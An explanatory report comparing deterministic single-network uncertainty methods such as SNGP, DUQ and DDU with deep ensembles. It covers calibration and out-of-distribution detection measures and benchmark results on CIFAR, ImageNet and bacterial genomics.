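# Deterministic uncertainty methods compared with deep ensembles

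## The two approaches and the tests used to compare them

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning gives each prediction of a neural network a number that indicates how far to trust it. A hospital that uses a classifier to read scans needs such a number to decide which scans a doctor should check. This report compares two kinds of method for producing it. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks, called *members*, that have the same design but are trained from different random starts. Its prediction is the average of the members' predictions, and its uncertainty estimate is based on that average and how much the members' predictions differ. A *deterministic uncertainty method*, or DUM, gives a prediction and an uncertainty estimate from a single pass through one network with fixed weights. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one network, so a DUM that worked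 as well would be the obvious choice. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2020 to 2024, and they have conflicting results on whether any DUM does work as well.

Both approaches exist mainly to estimate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. An example is a photograph of a lorry given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however much is collected, as when a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that this distinction is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either type depending on the chosen class of models and input features.

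Test inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under *distribution shift*, the image changes but its label stays valid, as when a photo of a cat is blurred. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input usually belongs to none of the classes in the training data. *Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble the training data, while *far-OOD* inputs plainly differ from it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, pictures from CIFAR-100 are near-OOD because they show different classes of much the same kind. Pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are far-OOD.

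### Why an ordinary classifier can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with K classes computes a score f_k for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

The probabilities add up to one for every input, so the network has no way to answer "none of these". The largest probability is the network's *confidence*. The *softmax baseline* measures uncertainty directly from these probabilities. It needs no extra computation, and any other method has to beat it.

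*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the most common kind of network becomes nearly certain of one class, rather than spreading the probability evenly, when an input is scaled up far enough. The proof concerns networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, t). Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α moves it along a ray. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with α, and the softmax turns the growing gap into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence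 of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The result holds for almost every x, provided that no region assigns identical weights to two classes, and Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network was very unlikely to break this condition. *Temperature scaling*, a common fix that divides all the logits by one constant, does not help here, because a larger α undoes it.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no image can be infinitely far from the training set. Hein and colleagues still measured high confidence on unfamiliar images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, where it was right 91% of the time. Its mean confidence was 0.800 on house numbers, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 and 0.825 on smoothed random noise, so it was more confident about noise than about objects just outside its ten classes.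 Even so, a random CIFAR-10 test image got a higher confidence than a random house number about 85% of the time. The softmax baseline is therefore weak but far from useless, and a method that claims to improve on it has to score well above chance.

The same team tried to fix the problem by training the network to spread its probabilities evenly on noise images and on slightly altered versions of them chosen to provoke high confidence. Mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.764. A remedy for far-OOD inputs may not help with near-OOD ones, which is one reason to separate the two in every comparison.

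Hein and colleagues also considered a radial basis function network, which does not become overconfident far from the training data. Its logits are weighted sums of bumps of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one around each training point x_l. Far from every training point, the bumps and therefore the logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. They called getting the same behaviour from a neural network an important open problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later gave one answer, adding an extra class that provably takes over the probability as an input moves away from the data. DUMs pursue the same aim by making distances between the network's internal features reflect distances between inputs. Ensembles leave each network unchanged and combine the predictions of several.

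### What a deep ensemble does about it

The recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. One trains M networks, by default five, each on the whole training set, with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the data. (The paper also includes an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which helped on some datasets only.) Giving each network its own random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, made the results worse; each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. At test time one averages the probabilities:

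p̄(y|x) = (1/M) · [p_1(y|x) + … + p_M(y|x)]

Averaging the networks' predictions improves accuracy as well as uncertainty estimates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Deep ensembles are useful on unfamiliar inputs because their members can disagree. Networks trained from different random starts reach different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute much of the method's success to these solutions lying in separate basins of the training loss, since a method that explores only one basin misses the differences between them. By Hein's theorem, each member's confidence approaches 1 far from the data, so the average depends almost entirely on which class each member predicts. If three of five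 members predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the ensemble's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which is suitably uncertain even though each network is overconfident. If all five predict "cat", the ensemble is as overconfident as any one of them.

Nothing in the training forces the members to disagree, so how well this works has to be tested. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' test, networks trained on handwritten digits received images of letters. The uncertainty on letters rose as the ensemble grew, and the members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. A well-known counterexample is the "two moons" data, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one per class. According to *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced an early DUM called DUQ, deep ensembles fail to estimate uncertainty well there, while DUQ succeeds.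 This result shows that disagreement among networks and distance from the data are separate quantities. However, a two-dimensional problem proves little about photographs, and according to the same paper, ensembles have done well on many large datasets.

The usual way to put a number on an ensemble's uncertainty is the entropy of its averaged prediction, or *predictive entropy*:

H[p̄] = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

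It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. It splits exactly into two parts:

H[p̄] = (1/M) · Σ_m H[p_m] + MI

The first part, the *expected entropy*, is the average of the members' entropies and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, the *mutual information* (MI) between the prediction and the choice of member, represents epistemic uncertainty.

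An example with two ensemble members and two classes shows how predictive entropy splits into expected entropy and mutual information. If both members assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the predictive entropy is 0.693 (with natural logarithms), the expected entropy is also 0.693, and the mutual information is zero, because the members agree that both classes are equally likely. If one member assigns 1 and 0 and the other assigns 0 and 1, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and 0.5, so the predictive entropy is again 0.693. But each member's own entropy is zero, so all of the predictive entropy is mutual information. Because predictive entropy is the same in both cases, it flags blurred familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. Whether that is desirable depends on what one wants to detect.

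Gillis and Trappenberg report a standing criticism of mutual information, which is that it can understate real disagreement when the members' predictions are spread out but different. For example, if one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, they favour different classes, yet the mutual information is only 0.02. Gillis and Trappenberg also discuss replacements that compare the members pair by pair, but they do not pick one because, they argue, the best measure depends on the ensemble and on the shift.

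### What the disagreement measures

For years the case for ensembles was mostly that they worked in practice. In Bayesian theory, epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters, given the data, and computing it requires the full probability distribution over parameters. An ensemble only repeats the training with new random seeds, so it was unclear why it should come close to this quantity.

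Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an answer from classical, frequentist statistics. They first show that with n training examples, n large, the Bayesian mutual information shrinks like 1/n. With two classes it is approximately

MI ≈ Var(p̂) / [2p(1 − p)]

where p is the true probability of one class and Var(p̂) is the variance of the model's estimate of it. A variance of 0.01 around a true probability of 0.5 gives 0.02, as in the example of the two mildly disagreeing members. The same variance around 0.9 gives 0.056. Epistemic uncertainty is thus high where the estimate wobbles although the truth is fairly clear-cut, and there more data would help most.

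A bootstrap estimate requires no Bayesian methods. It involves reweighting the training examples at random many times, retraining on each version, and computing the mutual information among the resulting networks. Jain and Bates prove that this estimate converges to the Bayesian quantity. It has two components, one reflecting how much predictions change when the data change and the other how much they change when only the random seed does. A deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it can capture only the second component.

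To estimate how much uncertainty an ordinary ensemble misses, the researchers trained one ensemble on the original data and others on the reweighted versions. They did this for two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), a small set of skin-lesion images and a set of news articles. The data component was between 0.21 (CIFAR-10) and 0.55 (skin lesions) times the size of the seed component, so the seed component made up roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the total. The ordinary ensemble's mutual information closely tracked the seed component, with fitted slopes of 0.83 to 0.94 and rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. On this account, an ensemble works because it measures most of the relevant uncertainty.

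The account has weaknesses, some of which Jain and Bates acknowledge. The proofs assume that the model family contains the truth and that the data determine the parameters uniquely, which is hard to believe of neural networks, and they hold only in the limit of infinite data. The measurements use test points from the four tasks, so they are better evidence about familiar inputs than about OOD ones. Still, they sharpen the contrast with DUMs, because a single network with fixed weights cannot measure variation across seeds.

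### What a deterministic method does instead

A deterministic uncertainty method (DUM) estimates uncertainty from where an input lies relative to the training data. Comparing pixels directly works poorly, because two pictures of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. DUMs therefore use the network's *features*, the numbers that one of its last layers computes from the image before the final classification.

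Ordinary training does not encourage a network's features to record that an input is unusual. For example, if inputs have two coordinates, the class may depend only on whether the first is −1 or +1, while the second is always near 0 in the training data. A network can then classify perfectly with the first coordinate as its only feature. It maps the input (1, 50), which is far from the training data, to the same feature as the ordinary input (1, 0), so no later calculation can separate them. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes this effect, called *feature collapse*, as the fundamental problem of networks trained only to discriminate between classes, because such networks can gain accuracy by discarding information.

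van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show it happening. They trained a network on two blobs of points in the plane and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained network squashed the plane onto a line, and a marked point that started well away from the data landed on top of one of the classes. They also found that the problem can be worse than neglect. Their method places a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, on top of the features, and they proved that the usual training objective for that combination actively rewards features that collapse together.

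The remedy in most DUMs is *distance awareness*, the property that uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. For the features to support it, their distances must roughly follow distances between inputs:

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must get different features. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, so that a tiny change in the image cannot throw its features across the map. The most common way to get both, approximately, is *spectral normalisation*: one caps the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances, and uses residual connections, which pass each layer's input forward alongside its output and so preserve differences. DUQ instead adds a penalty on the network's gradients, which is slower and, in the experience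 of van Amersfoort and colleagues, less stable. A smaller group of DUMs does without distance and makes the features informative by other means, for instance by training the network to reconstruct the image from them.

van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty of two existing Gaussian-process methods separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Without the distance constraint, one method assigned higher uncertainty to a random house number than to a random CIFAR-10 image 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. With the constraint, it did so 95.9% of the time. For the other method, the constraint version scored 95.8%, compared with 87.6% without it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 93.6% in all four cases, so a user could not have detected the problem from accuracy. However, the experiment also changed the network's architecture, so the improvement cannot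 be attributed to the constraint alone. The second method's score of 87.6% without the constraint also suggests that collapse can be partial.

Postels and colleagues also question the principle. The inequality requires a measure of distance between inputs, and spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance. They argue that this distance means little for images, which is why these methods compare learned features instead of pixels.

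DUMs differ in how they turn suitable features into an uncertainty score. Some compute it from the predicted probabilities. SNGP, for example, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that the class probabilities depend on distance from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the longer SNGP paper, argues that distance to the training data and distance to the boundary between classes are both reasonable measures of uncertainty, and that SNGP's probabilities reflect both.

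Other DUMs score an input by feature distance or feature density instead of using the predicted probabilities. DUQ uses the distance to the nearest class centre. DDU fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and scores an input by its feature density, which is how probable its features are under the fit. Low density means high uncertainty. *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, explains that DDU uses this score for epistemic uncertainty and reports the entropy of the softmax separately for aleatoric uncertainty, whereas DUQ has a single score that does not separate the two. The choice between probability-based and feature-based scores matters a good deal, because a density has no direct connection with whether the predicted label is right.

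### The measures

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are right. If a network is 90% confident on each of a hundred images, about ninety of its answers should be correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the N test inputs into bins B_s by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

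ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) · |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 80 are correct, the gap is 0.10. ECE is easy to understand, but a useless model can score well on it. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns each class a probability of 0.1 on every input has an ECE of zero, even though it can't tell the classes apart.

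*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) and the *Brier score* avoid this loophole. NLL is the average of −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, Σ_k (p_k − t_k)², where t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both. Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that on average a model scores best by reporting the true probabilities. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum being averaged, ten times as much as giving it 0.5. Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of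 classes, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

All three measures require probabilities. A feature density is not a probability of being right and has no natural scale, so its calibration cannot be assessed with them. The *AUROC* can still measure how well it ranks inputs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

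The literature uses AUROC for two different jobs. In *OOD detection* the positives are OOD inputs and the negatives are familiar ones. In *error detection* the positives are inputs that the model gets wrong and the negatives are inputs that it gets right. Postels and colleagues call good error detection "calibration", since most DUMs offer no probabilities to calibrate, and a reader who misses this will think that two papers contradict each other when they measured different things. They also point to a difference in kind. A detector could do well at spotting OOD inputs without any reference to the classifier, whereas error detection is always about one particular classifier's mistakes. (Two models with different mistakes therefore face slightly different tests.)

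In *selective prediction*, the system uses the uncertainty score to decide which inputs to leave to a person. The *accuracy–coverage curve* plots accuracy on the most certain inputs against the fraction of inputs kept, called the coverage. With a good score, accuracy rises as coverage falls. Some studies plot the error rate instead, which gives a risk–coverage curve. Others plot accuracy against a confidence threshold, but two methods may then have very different coverage at the same threshold. Postels and colleagues summarize the curve with one number, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which is 0 for a random ordering, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one worse than random.

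### How ensembles became the standard to beat

A 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues at Google established the reputation of deep ensembles under distribution shift. They trained standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity each. They compared ensembles of ten networks with the softmax baseline, temperature scaling, and several approximate Bayesian methods, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at test time and averages the predictions from many passes.

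These are the medians over the corrupted test sets. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 NLL | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.127 | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.102 | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.072 | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| Deep ensemble (10) | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.032 | 0.667 | 2.446 |

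The order of the methods changes with severity, which the medians don't show. At the lower quartile of ECE on CIFAR-10, where the damage is mild, temperature scaling was better than the ensemble, at 0.022 against 0.031. At the upper quartile it was worse, at 0.180 against 0.110. Temperature scaling's constant is fitted to undamaged images and becomes less suitable as the images get worse, so good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration under shift.

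To check whether the ensemble was just a bigger model, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network, which brought no improvement at medium or high severity. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Results were broadly similar on data other than photographs, with ensembles ahead on news articles and on a genomics task that mixed ten known classes of bacteria with sixty unknown ones. On the genomics task, however, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

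The ensembles did not do best on every dataset and measure. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method did better. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, 0.034 against 0.037, but a clearly worse Brier score. On a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, the ensemble's median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the softmax baseline's 0.097. The case for ensembles rested on their consistency across datasets and measures and on the simplicity of the method.

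This 2019 benchmark included no DUMs. DUQ and SNGP came out in 2020, and Ovadia and colleagues had in any case left out methods that model the density of inputs or contain a separate OOD detector, because a fair comparison with them seemed difficult. The closest method to a DUM that they tested, a Gaussian process as the last layer of an ordinary network without any distance constraint, did not stand out. Ensembles were therefore the standard in 2019, but they had not yet been compared with DUMs. In July 2026 Gillis and Trappenberg still used deep ensembles as the reference point for top performance in both calibration and OOD detection. They caution, based on later work, that the ensembles' apparent lead narrows once the individual networks are themselves properly calibrated.

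### One set of scores, two winners

An invented example shows how a DUM and an ensemble can each do better on the same six inputs, depending on the test. Inputs A, B, C and D are familiar, and E and F are OOD. Both models classify A, B and C correctly and D wrongly. The DUM scores inputs by feature density, with higher scores for lower density, and the ensemble scores them by predictive entropy. The two sets of scores can't be compared with each other, so only the order within each column matters.

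| Input | What it is | Density-based uncertainty | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar, right answer | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | familiar, right answer | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | familiar, right answer | 4 | 0.3 |
| D | familiar, wrong answer | 2 | 0.9 |
| E | OOD | 8 | 0.5 |
| F | OOD | 9 | 0.8 |

For OOD detection, pairing each of the two OOD inputs with each of the four familiar ones gives eight pairs. The density score ranks the OOD input higher in all eight, so its AUROC is 1.0. The ensemble ranks E and F above A, B and C but below D, so it orders six of the eight pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75.

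For error detection on the familiar inputs, AUROC is the fraction of the three correct answers that a method ranks below the one error, D. The density score ranks D above only A, so its AUROC is 1/3, which is worse than guessing. The ensemble ranks D above all three, so its AUROC is 1.0.

Selective prediction shows the same pattern. Before any rejection, accuracy on the familiar inputs is 3/4. Rejecting the input that density ranks as most uncertain removes C, which the model had classified correctly, so a human checks an answer that was already right and accuracy on the remaining inputs falls to 2/3. Rejecting by ensemble entropy instead removes D, the one error, and accuracy rises to 3/3.

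A method can therefore do better than another on one test and worse on a different one. An input like D might be an image that looks typical of the training data but sits near the border between two classes. Its features lie in a dense region, so a density score would not flag it, while the ensemble's probabilities are split. Postels and colleagues argue more generally that features are a poor basis for judging whether an answer is correct, because they also carry information unrelated to correctness. DDU's separate softmax entropy could in principle flag D, but the user would then need a rule for combining the two scores.

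The comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. A deployed classifier that has to answer every input will be wrong on E and F as well. If those count as errors, there are nine pairs of a wrong answer with a right one, and the ensemble orders all nine correctly while the density score orders seven. The ensemble did worse on the OOD test only because it ranked D, a wrong answer, above E and F. That ranking does no harm in a hospital that wants to avoid wrong answers, but a biologist searching camera-trap pictures for unknown species would have good reason to prefer the density score.

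## SNGP against ten-member ensembles

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, is a DUM that outputs class probabilities, so ECE and NLL apply to it just as they do to an ensemble. Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). A larger team revised it and ran new experiments for *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which is the source of the results below unless marked otherwise. The inventors were testing their own method, although one of them, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had earlier introduced deep ensembles.

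The motivation is a worst-case argument. Suppose that nothing at all is known about the right labels for inputs outside the training distribution, and that nature picks the least convenient ones. The best prediction is then

p(y|x) = p_net(y|x) · P(x is familiar) + (1/K) · P(x is unfamiliar)

where p_net is the trained network's prediction. Both papers prove that this is optimal for the Brier score and for NLL. A model can only follow the rule if it can judge how familiar an input is, and this is the case for distance awareness. The assumption about nature is harsh, though. A network with a "truck" class that sees a pickup truck has good reason to lean towards "truck", and the 2022 paper concedes that an even spread is too cautious there. The argument is therefore better suited to far-OOD inputs than to near-OOD ones.

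### How SNGP works

SNGP changes an ordinary residual network in two places, the hidden weights and the last layer.

*Spectral normalisation.* Each block of a residual network turns its input x into x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs. The block then multiplies distances by something between 1 − α and 1 + α, and L blocks in a row multiply them by something between (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, that range runs from 0.001 to 58, so the guarantee is loose even when it holds. To limit α, SNGP estimates the largest singular value λ̂ of each weight matrix W during training and shrinks any matrix that exceeds a bound c:

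W ← c · W / λ̂, if λ̂ > c

For photographs the researchers set c to 6. The theorem needs a stretch factor below 1, so at c = 6 it does not guarantee against feature collapse. They chose a loose bound because a tight one pushes each block towards leaving its input unchanged, which lowers accuracy, and because the estimate λ̂ is imprecise in convolutional layers anyway. They recommend the smallest c that keeps the original accuracy. Spectral normalisation may still help at c = 6, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

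*Random Fourier features.* The last layer approximates a Gaussian process on the network's features h. An exact Gaussian process compares every training example with every other, which for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means inverting a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP instead computes D = 1,024 new numbers from h:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Wh + b)

Here W holds random normal numbers and b holds random angles, and both stay fixed. The dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) is approximately σ² · exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). This expression measures similarity, and it equals σ² for identical features and is nearly zero for distant ones. The logit of class k is the dot product of φ(x) with a weight vector β_k, which training adjusts together with the rest of the network. The constant σ, called the *kernel amplitude*, strongly affects calibration.

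*The Laplace covariance.* Training gives one best value for the weights β. To find out how firmly the data pin that value down, SNGP uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty about β as a bell curve centred on the trained value. In the last epoch (the final pass through the training data) it adds up one matrix. With two classes this is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) · φ_i φ_iᵀ

where p_i is the predicted probability for training example i, I is the identity matrix and τ is a constant. Inverting the sum gives the covariance Σ. Each training example reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its own features. An example with p_i = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with p_i = 0.99 a weight of only 0.01. The variance of the logit for a new input is then

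v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

which is large when few training examples had features like those of x.

*The mean-field formula.* The logits are now uncertain quantities, and the class probabilities should be an average over their possible values. SNGP approximates this average by shrinking the logits:

p(y|x) = softmax( f(x) / √(1 + λ·v(x)) ), with λ = π/8

With two classes and a gap of 4 between the logits, the confidence is 0.98 if there is no variance. If λ·v is 3, the formula halves the gap to 2 and the confidence drops to 0.88. If λ·v is 15, the gap shrinks to 1 and the confidence drops to 0.73. The formula resembles temperature scaling, except that each input gets its own temperature.

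SNGP adds much less running time than an ensemble of ten. In 2020 Liu and colleagues measured 3.9 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary network, 6.3 for SNGP and 38.1 for the ensemble.

### Results on photographs

The main comparison uses a Wide ResNet-28-10, a large residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The ensemble has ten members, and every figure is an average over ten random seeds. The distribution-shift test uses test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For OOD detection, SVHN is the far-OOD set and the other CIFAR dataset is the near-OOD set. Each model's OOD score is its highest class probability. In the table, accuracy, ECE and NLL are for the corrupted images.

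| Trained on | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 79.0 | 0.153 | 1.042 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process layer only | 79.1 | 0.100 | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 79.3 | 0.099 | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble (10) | 80.4 | 0.092 | 0.768 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP ensemble (10) | 81.1 | 0.042 | 0.590 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
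| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 55.0 | 0.258 | 2.663 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian process layer only | 55.3 | 0.059 | 1.918 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 55.3 | 0.060 | 1.919 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble (10) | 57.6 | 0.146 | 2.078 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP ensemble (10) | 58.2 | 0.064 | 1.752 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, SNGP and the ensemble are about equally well calibrated, since their ECEs differ by only 0.007, less than SNGP's variation between seeds. On corrupted CIFAR-100, SNGP's ECE is less than half the ensemble's, and its NLL is also lower. The ensemble is still more accurate on both datasets, with or without corruption. On uncorrupted images, it scores 96.4% against SNGP's 95.7% on CIFAR-10, and 82.5% against 80.3% on CIFAR-100.

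Which method detects OOD images better depends on how far the images are from the training data. SNGP does better on house numbers, where ten ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 do no better than one (0.947 against 0.946). The ensemble does better on near-OOD images. SNGP gains almost nothing on these over an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100 (0.798 against 0.795), while the ensemble gains 0.019. These gaps are small, but they are many times the variation between seeds. A likely reason for the ensemble's advantage on near-OOD images is that their features are close to those of the training images. SNGP's variance then stays low and its logits hardly shrink, while ensemble members can still disagree about which class the image resembles.

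The choice of OOD score also affects the ranking. In 2020 Liu and colleagues scored every model with the *Dempster–Shafer* measure, K / (K + Σ_k exp f_k), which is high when all the logits are low. The softmax discards that information because it depends only on differences between logits. With this score SNGP beat the ensemble on all four OOD tests, including the two near-OOD tests, where it scored 0.905 against 0.888 and 0.801 against 0.780. These figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, so they can't be compared directly with the AUROC figures in the table, and the method also changed between the two papers. Still, SNGP went from beating the ensemble on near-OOD data in 2020 to losing to it in 2022.

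The later paper also reports results with the Dempster–Shafer score, but only for single networks. For models trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, this score raised SNGP's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.894 and the ordinary network's from 0.799 to 0.841. The ordinary network therefore did better than a ten-network ensemble using the usual score, which reached 0.812. On the near-OOD test, the Dempster–Shafer score lowered SNGP's AUROC from 0.798 to 0.784.

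### ImageNet and bacterial genomes

On ImageNet, the team used ResNet-50, a smaller standard network, and measured accuracy and calibration but not OOD detection. Each cell gives the result for clean images, then for corrupted images.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.2 / 40.5 | 0.032 / 0.103 | 0.939 / 3.21 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 76.0 / 41.3 | 0.017 / 0.049 | 0.93 / 3.06 |
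| SNGP | 76.1 / 41.1 | 0.013 / 0.045 | 0.93 / 3.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9 / 44.9 | 0.017 / 0.047 | 0.857 / 2.82 |
| SNGP ensemble | 78.1 / 44.9 | 0.039 / 0.050 | 0.851 / 2.77 |

The 2022 paper reports better calibration for SNGP than for the ensemble on ImageNet. On corrupted images, however, the difference is 0.002, with a variation of 0.012 for SNGP, so it would be fairer to call this a tie. The ensemble is 3.8 percentage points more accurate on those images, and its NLL is clearly lower. Someone who has to act on every prediction would prefer the ensemble here if they had the resources to run it.

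The genomics test uses the same kind of bacterial DNA task as the 2019 benchmark, but the ensemble had only five members instead of ten. SNGP matched it at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.672 against 0.671, while an ordinary network scored 0.640. The ensemble did better on accuracy (87.2% against 85.7%), ECE (0.014 against 0.019) and NLL (0.373 against 0.417). Neither detector is much use in practice, because at an AUROC of 0.67 it would misrank about a third of the pairs made up of one known and one unknown sequence.

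### Which part does the work

The model with only the Gaussian process layer scores almost the same as SNGP, even though it has no spectral normalisation and so nothing meant to prevent feature collapse. On corrupted images, the two differ in ECE by 0.001 on both CIFAR sets and by 0.004 on ImageNet. Their largest gap in OOD detection is 0.011, on CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where each model varies by about 0.02 between seeds. Spectral normalisation with an ordinary last layer also does little for the CIFAR models. It lowers ECE on corrupted images from 0.153 to 0.150 on CIFAR-10 and slightly raises it on CIFAR-100.

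The 2020 experiments had suggested the opposite. Liu and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.175 on corrupted CIFAR-10 for the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.090 with spectral normalisation added, which looked like strong support for preserving distances. The papers differ in several ways, including the approximation used for the final probabilities, but the difference most likely to matter is the kernel amplitude. The 2020 paper does not list it among the settings, while in the 2022 paper it was fitted to validation data. If a well-chosen amplitude removes most of the calibration error, spectral normalisation can reduce it only a little further.

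The benefit of spectral normalisation is clearest on two-dimensional toy data, though these results give little evidence of how the methods behave on photographs. On the two moons and a similar problem with two ovals, a ten-member ensemble and a Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation both gave low uncertainty to points far from the data. SNGP's uncertainty grew with distance from the data, much like that of an exact Gaussian process.

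Another result in the 2022 paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that SNGP works because its features preserve distances. The researchers also scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how the features vary. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this score had an AUROC of 0.891 with an ordinary network's features but only 0.742 with SNGP's. The researchers suspect that networks with a Gaussian process layer retain background details, which distort the raw distance. Subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.899.

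Spectral normalisation did matter in genomics, where it alone cut ECE from 0.049 to 0.025, while the Gaussian process layer alone cut it only to 0.041. Spectral normalisation also mattered in the paper's one experiment on text. However, the distance theorem is about residual blocks, so it does not cover the genomics network, which has one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one dense layer before the output. Limiting the weights is also a form of regularisation, which reduces overfitting, and this could explain the improvement without any appeal to distance. The rise in accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6% fits this explanation.

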